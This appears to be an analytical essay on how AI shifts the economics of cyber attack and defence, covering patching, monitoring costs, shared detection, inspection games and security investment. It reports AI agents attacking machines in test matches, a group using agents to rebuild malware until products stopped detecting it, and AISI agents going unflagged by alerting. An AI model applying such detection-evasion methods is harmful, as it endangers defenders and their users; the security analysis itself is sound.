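In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, the agency's Dave Chismon starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' are all political. As Martin (2026) summarises the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, an attacker's agent can tell whether an exploit worked, so it can keep trying without supervision. A defensive change often has no such signal, and it happens on a live system, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage the defender wanted to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take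 responsibility for it.

Some of the obstacles aren't technical, and spending more tokens won't remove them. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) lists the NCSC's examples, such as getting money to replace an old server or persuading someone to agree on a time for patching.

Chismon's argument applies much better to fixing weaknesses than to finding them. A defender that scans a copy of its own software gets the same clear signal as an attacker and can't break anything by trying. The NCSC also sees room for automation where mistakes are easy to reverse, and it is building a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks.

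*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) compares attack and defence in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a security training site. Two teams played each match, each with one agent to attack and one to defend, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The teams got identical machines with known weaknesses, and a match lasted 15 minutes.

| Outcome | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Broke into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
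| Patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept every service running | 23.9% |
| Patched a flaw, kept every service running and had no intruder | 15.2% |

Defence looks almost twice as successful as attack if any patch counts as a success. But 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw lost some service during the match, which fits Chismon's warning. Successful attacks decided only 3 of the 11 matches with a winner, and points for keeping services running decided the other 8.

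Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the attackers' 28.3 percent and either of the stricter measures of defence. This is weak evidence of parity, because with only 46 teams, the difference between break-ins and complete defence could, by a rough calculation, be as large as 30 percentage points in the attackers' favour. The strictest measure also counts a team as failing if it patched nothing, even if nobody broke in. The defending agents had full control of their machines from the start, while the attackers had only a network address. Newer models would probably do better in both roles, but it isn't clear in which role they would improve more.

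### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that increased investment by both attacker and defender can favour attack at first and defence later. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, when both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. When both search thoroughly, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds.

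That example assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds before an attacker can use it. If x is the share of flaws that each side finds, and g is the share of the defender's finds that it fixes in time, then:

usable flaws = 100 × x × (1 − gx)

| Share each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Fixes 80 percent | Fixes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 |
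| 90% | 9 | 25 | 50 |

With slower repairs, the shift in the defender's favour comes later and is smaller. If the defender fixes half or less of what it finds, better search on both sides always helps the attacker. Repair capacity is therefore at least as important as the token budget. A defender that can't keep up with its existing reports would gain more from hiring another engineer than from running another scan.

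In the same model, the defender gains no sudden advantage by outspending the attacker. Suppose each $10,000 of searching finds half of the remaining flaws, the attacker spends $10,000, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker then has 25 usable flaws if the defender also spends $10,000, about 12 if the defender spends $20,000, and about 6 even if the defender spends $30,000, three times the attacker's budget. But if both sides use the same AI model and it finds the same flaws for each, a defender who searches first can spend the same amount as the attacker and leave the attacker no usable flaws.

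A defender should keep searching as long as the next scan prevents more loss than the scan and any repairs cost. The attacker's budget matters only because it affects how likely the remaining flaws are to cause a loss. A shop with $20,000 at stake has no reason to outspend a gang that would pay $100,000 for a flaw in software used by thousands of shops, but the software's maker might have reason to.

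### How much monitoring is still needed

Fixing flaws lowers p, the chance that an attempt succeeds if no monitor stops it. A monitor then prevents fewer losses for the same money. Its break-even loss is h ÷ (qdp), so halving p would double it, from $113 to about $225 in the invented phishing case. A defender who spends heavily on repairs can in principle spend less on watching for attacks that use those flaws.

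But many attackers don't need a software flaw. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report, which attributes 20 percent of breaches to exploited vulnerabilities, 22 percent to abused passwords and other credentials, and 16 percent to phishing. They also cite Mandiant, which investigates intrusions for its clients and puts these shares at 33, 16 and 14 percent in cases where it could identify the route. So even perfect software would have blocked the route used in only a fifth to a third of these intrusions, and some of those attackers would have found another.

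AI agents also use easy methods. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In November, NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which used a new kind of weakness (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency says that cheap open models and illegal resellers of AI access have lowered attackers' costs. These attackers are using their tokens to try known weaknesses in more places, so searching for new flaws will not stop them.

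Monitoring also has to cover the time between when a flaw is discovered and when its fix is installed, which can be long for organisations that struggle to patch. Monitoring may work well against attacks with many steps, because each step gives the defender another chance to notice. If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of catching each of 32 steps, and the chances are independent, it has an 81 percent chance of catching the attack. At 2 percent a step, it still has a 48 percent chance.

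AISI's first tests can't show how much this would have hindered the models, because nobody was defending the network and setting off an alert carried no penalty. In another exercise, AISI had AI agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform. All of the models found problems worth fixing, and one basic commercial alerting system, set up as it was on the real platform, flagged none of their activity. With a monitor like that, the chance of detection at each step is close to zero, so a longer attack is no easier to catch. Organisations that rely on monitoring while they patch should test their own alerts in the same way.

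## Adaptive attackers, shared detection and small defenders

A monitor that passes a test today may fail once attackers have studied it. The calculations so far assume that the detection rate stays fixed however much attackers spend, but the group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage had agents rebuild its malware until security products stopped detecting it. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this kind of adaptation mathematically. In the model, the attacker's spending on AI makes attacks stronger against everybody and also weakens whatever defences the defender has deployed.

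### How adaptation changes the balance

Bono asks how much one more unit of the attacker's investment raises the chance of a breach, and divides that by how much one more unit of the defender's investment lowers it. The result is R:

R = h′(1 + δds) ÷ (hδs) + kd ÷ δ

| Symbol | Meaning in Bono's model |
|---|---|
| d | how much AI defence is deployed |
| h | amplification, or how many times stronger AI has made the attacker (1 if the attacker has invested nothing) |
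| h′ | the amplification that the attacker's next unit would add |
| δ | how effective each unit of defence still is |
| k | erosion, or how much of that effectiveness the attacker's next unit would remove |
| s | signal, or how much information about attacks the defender can process |

These letters apply only to this model. Here d is an amount of investment, not the detection rate, so it can be larger than 1. Bono also uses a for the attacker's investment, not the attempt cost.

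The first term of the sum is what the attacker gains from stronger attacks, and the second is what it gains from weakening the defence. Suppose the attacker has invested nothing yet (a = 0), so h is 1. If h′ is 0.5 and δ, s and k are all 1, then R is 0.5 when no defence is deployed. When d is 2, the first term is 1.5 and the second is 2, so R is 3.5.

The defence was not necessarily a mistake. The next table is based on an assumed 50 percent chance of a breach when neither side has invested.

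| | No defence deployed | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach | 50% | 25% |
| Added by another 0.1 units of attack | 1.25 points | 2.19 points |
| Removed by another 0.1 units of defence | 2.5 points | 0.63 points |
| R | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The defence halved the chance of a breach. R rose because adding more defence now lowers that chance by less than it did at first, and because the attacker now has a defence to weaken. If a breach would cost $1 million, another 0.1 units of defence would still be worth about $6,250.

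R compares units of attack and defence. To convert it to a ratio per dollar, like the marginal ratio used earlier, we multiply R by the cost of a unit of defence and divide by the cost of a unit of attack. If a unit of defence costs $1,000 and a unit of attack costs $4,000, an R of 3.5 becomes 0.875, and the defender gets slightly more for each dollar. If the cost of a unit of attack falls to $1,000, the ratio rises to 3.5.

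Bono treats an R below 1 as favouring the defender, but the value of R depends on what counts as a unit. If defence were measured in units half the size, R would double, the cost of each unit would halve, and only the per-dollar ratio would stay the same. Nobody has measured these units or their prices, so we can't use the model to tell which side is ahead today.

It does suggest how the two sides' spending might develop. As the defence grows, the attacker at first has more reason to invest, because there is more to weaken, but a strong enough defence makes further investment unattractive. If there is only one resting point, both sides settle there wherever they start. A defender who starts late ends up in the same position but suffers more breaches on the way. Bono proves that there is at most one resting point where both sides invest, assuming that defences don't lose their effectiveness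 too quickly.

Adapting also takes practice, which the formula leaves out. *Whetstones* (Luo, 2026), a single researcher's laboratory study, argues that defenders can learn offline from huge stores of ordinary activity, while attackers have to learn from live attempts that may expose them. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) describes a similar difficulty, which is that criminals need a large collection of past victims to learn to predict which people are worth attacking. But a small firm that sees two attacks a month has hardly any more to learn from than the attacker does, so most of this advantage belongs to defenders who have a lot of data or can share it.

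### Sharing signals between surfaces

A company has many surfaces where an attacker might get in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Bono assumes in his main case that the defender has a fixed capacity for processing signals and must divide it among the surfaces, so with ten surfaces, each gets a tenth. Sharing information between surfaces makes up for this if what the defender learns on one helps on the others, as when a web address from a phishing email also identifies an infected laptop.

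If N is the number of surfaces and γ is how much of a signal on one surface is useful on another, then before either side has invested:

R = h′N ÷ (δs × [1 + γ(N − 1)])

With the same values as before, this gives:

| Surfaces | No sharing | γ = 10% | γ = 50% | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Without sharing, adding surfaces spreads the defence more thinly, until it has almost no effect on any one of them. With full sharing, R doesn't depend on the number of surfaces. Even a little sharing helps a lot, because with 10 percent sharing R never rises above 5, however many surfaces there are.

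Bono writes that full sharing "completely" neutralises the attacker's advantage from extra surfaces. This is true of R but not of the chance of a breach. If each surface has an independent 1 percent chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 10 percent for a company with ten surfaces and about 63 percent for a company with 100. Removing unneeded surfaces is therefore still worthwhile.

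The result also depends on whether detection capacity can grow with traffic. Analysts' attention is limited and has to be divided, as it was at curl. Automated inspection at a fraction of a cent per item can grow with the traffic, and when it does, extra surfaces don't leave less capacity for each one, even if nothing is shared. Full sharing is also unrealistic, because it requires a signal from email to be as useful for protecting a laptop as a signal from the laptop itself. The model also includes no cost for connecting systems that different companies built.

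Attackers may respond by avoiding attacks that touch several surfaces, since those leave more traces for defenders to connect. Bono expects a determined attacker, such as a state, to switch to simpler, less powerful methods rather than give up.

### Who would pay for shared detection

Bono extends the argument from one company's surfaces to many companies. Some campaigns can be recognised only by someone who sees several victims at once, so companies would gain from pooling what they see. But this kind of detection is a public good, meaning everyone benefits whether or not they contributed.

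Suppose 100 companies could each contribute data at a cost of $1,000 a year, and each contribution would save every company $50. If all of them contributed, each would spend $1,000 and save $5,000. But a company's own contribution would save it only $50, so each would do better to let the others pay. Bono argues this in words but hasn't derived it from a model with many defenders.

Bono's employer, Microsoft, has an interest in the answer because it sells pooled detection. Its *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* advertises an AI assistant for security staff that draws on "global threat intelligence". Bono's Microsoft staff profile, *James Bono*, says he works in the security division and lists the demand for security products among his subjects. The assumptions of fixed capacity and free sharing both make a large shared platform look better, though Microsoft's interest doesn't make the algebra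 wrong.

Independent evidence suggests that companies share too little. In 2008, Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton studied the firms that banks hire to get phishing websites removed. The firms expected to do this within hours, but Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* reports that the sites lasted a few days on average. The firms weren't sharing the addresses they found with each other. Moore compared lists from two of the larger firms and found that the firm under contract to a bank had missed more than a third of the pages impersonating its clients, according to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*. In other cases the firm learned of a site only after someone else had found it, and the delay kept the site up for an average of two extra days (Clayton, quoted in CircleID, 2008).

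In a post quoted by Shostack + Friends Blog (2008), Moore and Clayton estimated the extra money at risk at $326 million a year. They called their method "rough and ready", and money at risk is not the same as money lost. However, the estimate covers only two firms' lists. The wasted effort is clear even without the estimate, because somebody had already paid to find these sites.

Sharing the addresses of phishing sites would have cost the take-down firms very little, but they were competing for the banks' business and a longer list was a selling point. Antivirus companies share even though they also compete. Moore and Clayton proposed that the take-down firms exchange their raw lists and each pick out its own clients' sites, as Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* explains. Moore told Harvard Magazine that he had tried to persuade the firms and failed. Better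 AI detection wouldn't have removed their commercial reason not to share.

### Why so many weak targets went unattacked

Careless people and firms have fared better than we would expect if attackers adapt and companies don't cooperate. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) noted that most of the two billion people then online ignored most security advice. They reused passwords, chose pets' names for them and put off updates. Yet estimates put the share who had an account hijacked in a year below 5 percent.

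Their explanation is that a criminal attacks many people and has to profit on average. Suppose one person in 1,000 uses a dog's name as a password and has mentioned the dog online, and that breaking into such an account earns $100. Looking for the name costs $1 of labour per person. The attacker can't tell in advance who has made this mistake, so has to spend $1,000 checking 1,000 people to earn $100. The careless person escapes because the other 999 don't have this weakness, which makes the attack unprofitable.

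So other people's caution protects you in a mass attack, but it can put you at greater risk when an attacker picks targets one at a time. Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues (2011) study a game in which the attacker always compromises whoever has the least protection and no one else, so a firm that improves its defences may just divert the attack to a neighbour. Bono expects firms to overspend on their own security for this reason. This reasoning doesn't apply to a gang that can attack everyone, because it doesn't have to choose between targets.

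*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of targets, such as spam, from attacks that take effort for each person. AI has made that effort much cheaper, though not free. If an attack on 1,000 people brings in $100 and finding the name of each person's dog costs $1, the attacker loses $900. If a model can find each name for 1 cent, the attacker makes $90.

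When attempts cost less, attackers can also profit from less accurate targeting. Herley considers a population where one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and a criminal who needs one success in every 20 attempts to make money. The criminal must find a sign that is 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among everyone else. Such signs are rare. On the figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to a fiftieth of what it was, one success in 1,000 is enough, and the sign needs to be only ten times as common. A criminal whose screening was as accurate as a mammogram would then make money instead of losing it.

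People who relied on being too much trouble to attack have lost some of that protection, but that doesn't mean they will all be robbed. Banks still reverse fraudulent transfers, and criminals still need money mules and launderers, whose numbers grow much more slowly than the supply of AI tokens.

### Trailing-edge organisations

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, make this argument about companies. They call a company "trailing-edge" if it runs old software, has too few security staff and is slow to install updates. They cite a British government survey in which 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor sign-in and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. They argue that spending little on security was often a reasonable bet because vulnerable companies far outnumbered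 skilled attackers.

The simulated takeovers described earlier give a rough idea of how AI changes which firms are worth attacking. An expert would cost about $2,000 for the first network, while an AI agent took over a harder one for about $50. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the amount an attacker must gain from each success to break even falls from $20,000 to $500. A firm from which a criminal could extract $5,000 therefore becomes worth attacking. Real attacks will often cost more than that simulated run, but the firm would still be worth attacking at $400 an attempt.

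Murphy and Stone also expect AI to let less skilled people carry out attacks and to make culprits harder to identify. A campaign in early 2026 fits the first prediction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026) reports Amazon's finding that an attacker with limited technical ability used several commercial AI services to compromise over 600 firewalls across more than 55 countries in less than six weeks. The report doesn't give the attacker's earnings, and someone without AI might also have compromised some of these firewalls.

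AI should help the defenders of such companies too. Murphy and Stone expect it to keep track of which machines a company has, work out which ones a new flaw affects and spot suspicious activity on the network. It can also save analysts time. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), analysts with a Microsoft agent identified up to 6.5 times as many genuine phishing reports per minute as analysts without it. Microsoft was testing its own product, though, and a company needs an analyst to benefit from the agent. Murphy and Stone point out that each company also has to fit such tools to its own systems, which takes staff it doesn't have.

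Their main example, the credit agency Equifax, is a large company whose problems went beyond money. Equifax learned of a critical flaw in March 2017 and patched most of its systems within days, but it missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax didn't shut it down until 30 July. The attackers took records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an audit had recommended that Equifax automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its systems. Equifax failed to set up that list, which would probably have included the old application, as would an inventory made by AI.

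Equifax later paid at least $380 million to compensate consumers, or about $2.60 per person affected. A company that expects to bear so little of the harm has little reason to prevent it. Murphy and Stone expect many trailing-edge companies to start spending only after an attack. If many are attacked at about the same time, they will compete for the same few specialists.

### What pooling costs

Joining a pool may be the only way a small firm can afford good detection. Suppose a phishing campaign sends ten messages to each of 10,000 firms, and one recipient in 1,000 reports the message. A firm on its own has about a 1 percent chance of getting a report. A provider that filters mail for all 10,000 firms can expect the first report after about 1,000 messages, and could then block the other 99,000.

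This only works if the provider can tell that the messages are part of the same campaign. The wording is a poor clue because AI can write every message differently, but the messages may still share a link or a sending account. Microsoft's filter stopped the AI-written campaign of August 2025 partly because the link led to a domain with a record of phishing.

But pools favour providers that are already large. A provider with more customers sees more attacks, and better detection then attracts more customers. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) presents a theoretical model of competing digital platforms in which a platform's market share rises with its security. Platforms in the model also have reason to match each other's improvements, so users may benefit while the competition lasts. Once a provider has no serious rivals, it could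 charge small firms most of what the pool saves them.

The privacy risk of sharing depends on what goes into the pool. A list of phishing addresses contains almost nothing about the people targeted. Full messages and network logs can reveal customers' names, business plans and what each employee did that day. Sharing them may also help detect more attacks, so a firm has to decide how much confidential material to hand over. Customers whose data is in those messages usually have no say in the decision.

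When many firms depend on one provider, its mistakes reach all of them at once. netwars' *The Sutton effect* recounts how the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all 29,000 of its clients in July 2024, causing widespread outages. Suppose a shared service saves each client $10,000 a year, but once in ten years it causes an outage that costs each of them $50,000. The service is still worth having on average, since the outage cancels only half of the savings, but a small firm may not survive the year in which it happens.

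Attackers also have more reason to study a defence that thousands of firms rely on. In Bono's model, the return on weakening a defence grows with the amount deployed, and a method that gets past a shared monitor works against every customer. They may instead break into the provider itself. Bono accepts that shared signals can't prevent this and can only help detect what the intruders do next.

Firms can avoid some of this dependence by sharing information without all using the same monitor. If several providers exchange lists of phishing sites but each runs its own software, a bad update or an attacker's workaround affects only one provider's customers. Each provider would still have to check what it receives, because an attacker could submit a legitimate shop's web address to get it blocked. The exchange also depends on the largest provider, which gives up more than it gets by sharing with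 smaller rivals and might take part only if a regulator or its biggest customers insisted.

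## When monitoring costs more than it is worth

Sharing detection lowers what each firm pays for it, but a cheap monitor can still be a waste of money, and a monitor that is worth every cent may still leave attackers in business. Monitoring can fail in three ways:

- **Inspection failure**: inspecting one more item costs more than the loss it avoids, so h > qdpL.
- **Channel failure**: monitoring plus the losses that remain cost more than the channel is worth, so N × [h + q(1 − d)pL] > W.
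- **Deterrence failure**: monitoring is affordable, but attacks still pay, so h < qdpL and (1 − d)pV > a.

As before, h is the average cost of inspecting an item and reviewing it if the monitor flags it. N is the number of items that arrive, and W is what the channel is worth to its owner and honest users before they pay for any of this.

### One mailbox under growing attack

The hypothetical filter from earlier handles 9,900 honest messages. It catches 95 percent of phishing and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest mail. Each inspection costs a tenth of a cent, and each review costs 50 cents. One in 100 delivered phishing messages succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1,000 and earns the attacker $50. Suppose the honest mail is worth $1,000 in total, or about 10 cents a message, and only the number of phishing messages changes.

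| Phishing messages | Share of all mail | Cost of monitoring | Losses prevented | Losses that remain | Value left out of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | $62 | $48 | $3 | $936 |
| 100 | 1% | $107 | $950 | $50 | $843 |
| 500 | 4.8% | $297 | $4,750 | $250 | $453 |
| 1,000 | 9.2% | $535 | $9,500 | $500 | −$35 |

With 5 phishing messages, the filter costs more than it saves, which is an inspection failure. It pays for itself from the seventh message on. Channel failure begins at 964 messages, when users would be better off without email. Without the filter, it would begin at just over 100 messages. Deterrence failure doesn't depend on volume, because the attacker makes 1.5 cents per message whether they send 100 or 1,000.

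An owner who sees only 5 phishing messages should still be careful about switching the filter off. Without it, the attacker's profit per message would rise from 1.5 cents to 49 cents, and the attacker would probably send more. Seven unfiltered messages would cost $70 on average, more than the $64 the owner and users lose with the filter running. The test for inspection failure therefore has to use the number of attacks that would arrive without the monitor, which nobody can observe while it is running.

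Cheaper inspection barely postpones channel failure. Free inspection would raise the limit from 964 phishing messages to 975. Cutting the cost of a review from 50 cents to 10 would raise it to about 1,640, and combining that with a filter that caught 99 percent of phishing would raise it to about 4,900.

In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical study of attackers and defenders who copy successful strategies, deterrence requires a detection rate above 1 minus the ratio of the attacker's cost to the benefit. For the mailbox, this is the 98 percent calculated earlier, and it rises to 99.8 percent if the cost of a message falls from 1 cent to a tenth of a cent. Each tenfold fall in the cost of an attempt reduces the share of attacks that the filter can miss to a tenth of what it was.

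### The argument that monitoring becomes unaffordable

Happe and colleagues warn that anyone with access to a language model can flood security teams with plausible false reports, and they compare this to a denial-of-service attack on human expertise. They also think that defensive AI could restore the balance in the long run. A stronger claim, that monitoring as such will become unaffordable, needs four premises:

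- The cost of attacking falls faster than the cost of detecting attacks.
- When attempts get cheaper, attackers make proportionally more of them.
- The defender has to inspect every item.
- The defender can't pass the cost on to anyone else.

Some channels meet all four conditions, but most do not. A volunteer project with an open queue for security reports, as curl had, comes close to meeting them all.

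### When model prices fall for both sides

If model prices fall equally for both sides, the ratio of their model costs stays the same, so who gains depends on the costs that don't fall. Suppose the attacker's 1 cent per message is 0.8 cents for tokens and 0.2 cents for accounts and web domains. Each extra phishing message costs the defender 0.1 cents in tokens to inspect, plus the cost of a review 95 percent of the time. The table shows the effect of token prices falling to a tenth of their current level.

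| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost per message | 1 cent | 0.28 cents |
| Defender's cost if people review at 50 cents | 47.6 cents | 47.5 cents |
| Defender's cost if a model reviews at 10 cents | 9.6 cents | 0.96 cents |

The price cut helps the attacker when people do the reviewing, because the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's rises from 48 to 170, but hurts the attacker when a model does it, because the ratio falls from 9.6 to 3.4. This assumes that the model reviews as accurately as people do, which is plausible for some work, such as identifying AI-made music, but much less plausible for judging claims about a complicated program.

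*Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) predicts that AI will make discovery abundant, while "absorption", a defender's capacity to turn security signals into action, will remain the scarce resource.

The attacker also has costs that cheaper tokens don't remove. Luo argues that one new detection rule can protect millions of machines, while an attacker has to adapt to each environment separately. A rule that blocks a program by name is easy to evade by renaming the program. A monitor that compares a program with normal activity is harder to evade, because the attacker has to imitate normal behaviour in every respect the monitor measures. The defender's advantage is smaller when many firms share one monitor.

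### How many more attacks?

A tenfold fall in the cost of an attempt need not bring ten times as many attempts. In the mailbox example, it would raise the attacker's profit per message by 60 percent, from 1.5 cents to 2.4 cents. An attacker who was already writing to every promising address would earn more but would have no one new to write to.

The larger effect comes from targets that weren't worth attacking before. With a 95 percent detection rate, a message that costs 1 cent must earn more than 20 cents on average when it gets through. If the message costs a tenth of a cent, it must earn more than 2 cents. The number of new attempts depends on how many people are worth between 2 and 20 cents to an attacker. If the number of people worth at least a given amount doubles whenever that amount halves, attempts would rise tenfold. If it doubles only when the amount falls to a quarter, they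 would rise about threefold.

These new targets are also less profitable to attack. If their losses stay at 20 times the attacker's gain, as in the mailbox, each delivered message would cost them between 40 cents and $4 on average, compared with $10 for the original targets. The number of attacks therefore grows faster than the harm. Nearly all of these messages would still be worth catching, except those sent to a few of the least profitable targets, who would lose less than the 47.6 cents it costs to inspect and review a message.

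More attacks also raise the base rate, which lowers the cost of catching each one, as in the earlier example of a million items. Here the defender pays $59 to inspect the honest mail and clear its false alarms, no matter how much phishing arrives. Each phishing message caught costs $13 when the mail contains 5, $1.13 when it contains 100 and 56 cents when it contains 1,000. Monitoring therefore costs only five times as much when attacks rise tenfold, from 100 to 1,000.

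### Inspecting only some of the items

A monitor that checks a sample can work well against a weakness or an attacker that stays in place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 safeguards each year and recognizes 80 percent of the faulty ones checked. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32 percent in one audit and 69 percent over three. The paper recommends improving the checks and aiming them at the places where faults are likely, rather than adding auditors.

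The same arithmetic applies to an account that sends many phishing messages. If the filter inspects one message in ten and recognises 95 percent of the phishing it inspects, it has a 63 percent chance of catching the account within 10 messages and a 99 percent chance within 50. But if the attacker sends each message from a new account, the filter catches fewer than one in ten of the messages.

Sampling can still stop such attacks if the defender punishes those it catches. Let i be the share of items that the monitor inspects at random and F the penalty for each attack it catches. An attempt then pays only if

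(1 − id)pV > a + idF

For the mailbox, this gives the following penalties.

| Share of mail inspected | Penalty needed for each phishing message caught | Cost of monitoring the honest mail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 cents | $59.40 |
| 10% | $4.66 | $5.94 |
| 1% | $51 | $0.59 |

If the defender inspected everything, a penalty of less than 2 cents would be enough to deter attacks. A large enough penalty would deter them even if the defender inspected almost nothing.

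Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that if offenders care only about the average punishment they can expect, society can lower the chance of conviction, raise the punishment to match, and spend less on police and courts without increasing crime. In the extreme case, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous penalty.

Becker did not think that real offenders behaved this way. The studies he cites found that the chance of conviction usually affected crime more than the size of the punishment, so replacing inspections with harsher penalties would deter less than the formula predicts. Harsh penalties also make mistakes more serious. At 1 percent inspection, the filter would still flag about one of the 9,900 honest senders, and that sender would face a $51 penalty if the reviewer got it wrong.

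Imposing penalties costs money too. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) separates the fixed costs of enforcement from those that rise with the number of offenders. The cost of running a mail filter depends mostly on the volume of honest mail, while the cost of closing accounts, hearing appeals and pursuing senders depends on how many attackers the filter catches.

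### When the inspector can also change course

So far, the defender has chosen an inspection rate and kept to it. In an inspection game, the inspector also responds to what offenders do. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the standard version. An offence is profitable if nobody inspects, but the penalty for being caught is larger than the profit. An inspection costs money, and catching an offender earns the inspector a reward larger than that cost.

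Neither side can settle on one choice. If everyone behaves, inspecting is a waste, so the inspector stops. Offences then become safe and people start to commit them, so inspecting pays again. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, at these rates:

share who offend = inspection cost ÷ inspector's reward

share inspected = offender's gain ÷ penalty

If an inspection costs $1, catching an offender is worth $20, an offence earns $50 and the penalty is $200, then 5 percent of people offend and the inspector checks 25 percent of people. Doubling the penalty to $400 halves the inspections and leaves the offence rate at 5 percent. Halving the cost of an inspection reduces the offence rate to 2.5 percent. In this model, cheaper AI inspection should reduce attacks, while harsher penalties should only reduce the number of inspections.

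People in experiments don't follow the model exactly. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites laboratory studies in which higher penalties reduced inspection, as predicted, but also discouraged offenders more than the model predicts. Ishikawa and Fontanari get a similar result by simulating people who copy whoever did better. High penalties usually eliminated crime, and so did penalties barely above the gain from crime, while penalties in between worked least well. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty did not matter.

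An inspector can also escape the cycle by announcing an inspection rate and keeping to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. In the example, a commitment to check 26 percent makes the offence unprofitable for everyone. It is hard to keep paying for inspections that find nothing. Software can keep to the announced rate more easily than a police force can, provided its owner doesn't cut its budget after a quiet year.

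### Penalties and disposable accounts

Most online attackers will never pay a fine. The usual penalty is a closed account, which costs the attacker only the price of a new one. If a replacement account costs $5, the mailbox filter can deter the attacker by inspecting a little over 9 percent of messages. At $1, it has to inspect 34 percent, and at 5 cents, 94 percent. At 1 cent, even full inspection isn't enough. AI may lower this price further if it can fill in registration forms and pass simple tests.

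*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that honest newcomers are worse off when anyone can take a new name for free. In the paper's model, strangers meet at random and can cooperate or cheat. Everyone cooperates when names are fixed, because each player can punish a known cheat at the next meeting. But when new names are free, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. If a few players are also malicious or make occasional mistakes, no arrangement achieves much more cooperation than treating all newcomers badly until they have earned some trust.

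A monitor can apply the same idea by inspecting all mail from new accounts and only a sample of mail from established ones. If a tenth of honest mail comes from new accounts and the monitor checks one in ten of the other messages, it inspects 19 percent of honest mail. New senders face more delays and false alarms. Attackers also have reason to hijack established accounts, like the small business's account in the campaign that Microsoft caught in August 2025, so the sample can't be too small. Fees and identity checks also make accounts harder to replace.

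### Passing on the cost

Many defenders can pass on the cost of monitoring. A bank can include fraud checks in its charges, and a mail provider can include filtering in a subscription. In the earlier example, a provider that bore only a tenth of its customers' losses could save $12 by switching off the filter. If it charged 2 cents for each honest message, it would collect $198, more than the filter's $107 cost. The customers would still be much better off, because the filter saves them $855. The premise that defenders can't pass on the cost fits volunteer projects and free services much better than it fits banks.

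But charging users can't save a channel that costs them more in total than it is worth. With 1,000 phishing messages, monitoring and the remaining losses cost about 10.5 cents per honest message, more than the 10.1 cents each is worth. The users who value the channel least would leave first. If half of the honest mail disappeared and the attackers kept sending 1,000 messages, the cost would rise to about 20 cents per honest message, and more users would leave. A channel could lose its users this way well before the average user had reason to give it up. Attackers might also send less as their potential victims left, which would slow or stop the departures.

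### How much to spend on security

Most owners have to decide how much to spend on monitoring, not just whether to monitor. The standard rule, from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), is to keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

One of their examples involves a firm that can expect to lose $200,000 if it does nothing. Spending z dollars on security reduces this to

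remaining loss = $200,000 ÷ (1 + z ÷ $100,000)

The firm minimizes its total expected cost by spending $41,421, or about 21 percent of the original expected loss. It then expects to lose another $141,421, for a total of about $183,000. If it spent $100,000, the remaining expected loss would fall to $100,000, but the total would be $200,000, the same as if it had spent nothing. The spending beyond $41,421 costs more than the losses it prevents.

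For two broad families of such curves, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. They also show that the most vulnerable systems aren't always the best ones to protect. In one example with $400,000 at stake, spending pays only if an attack's chance of success is between roughly 10 and 70 percent. Below that range there is little risk to remove, and above it each dollar removes too little risk to be worth spending.

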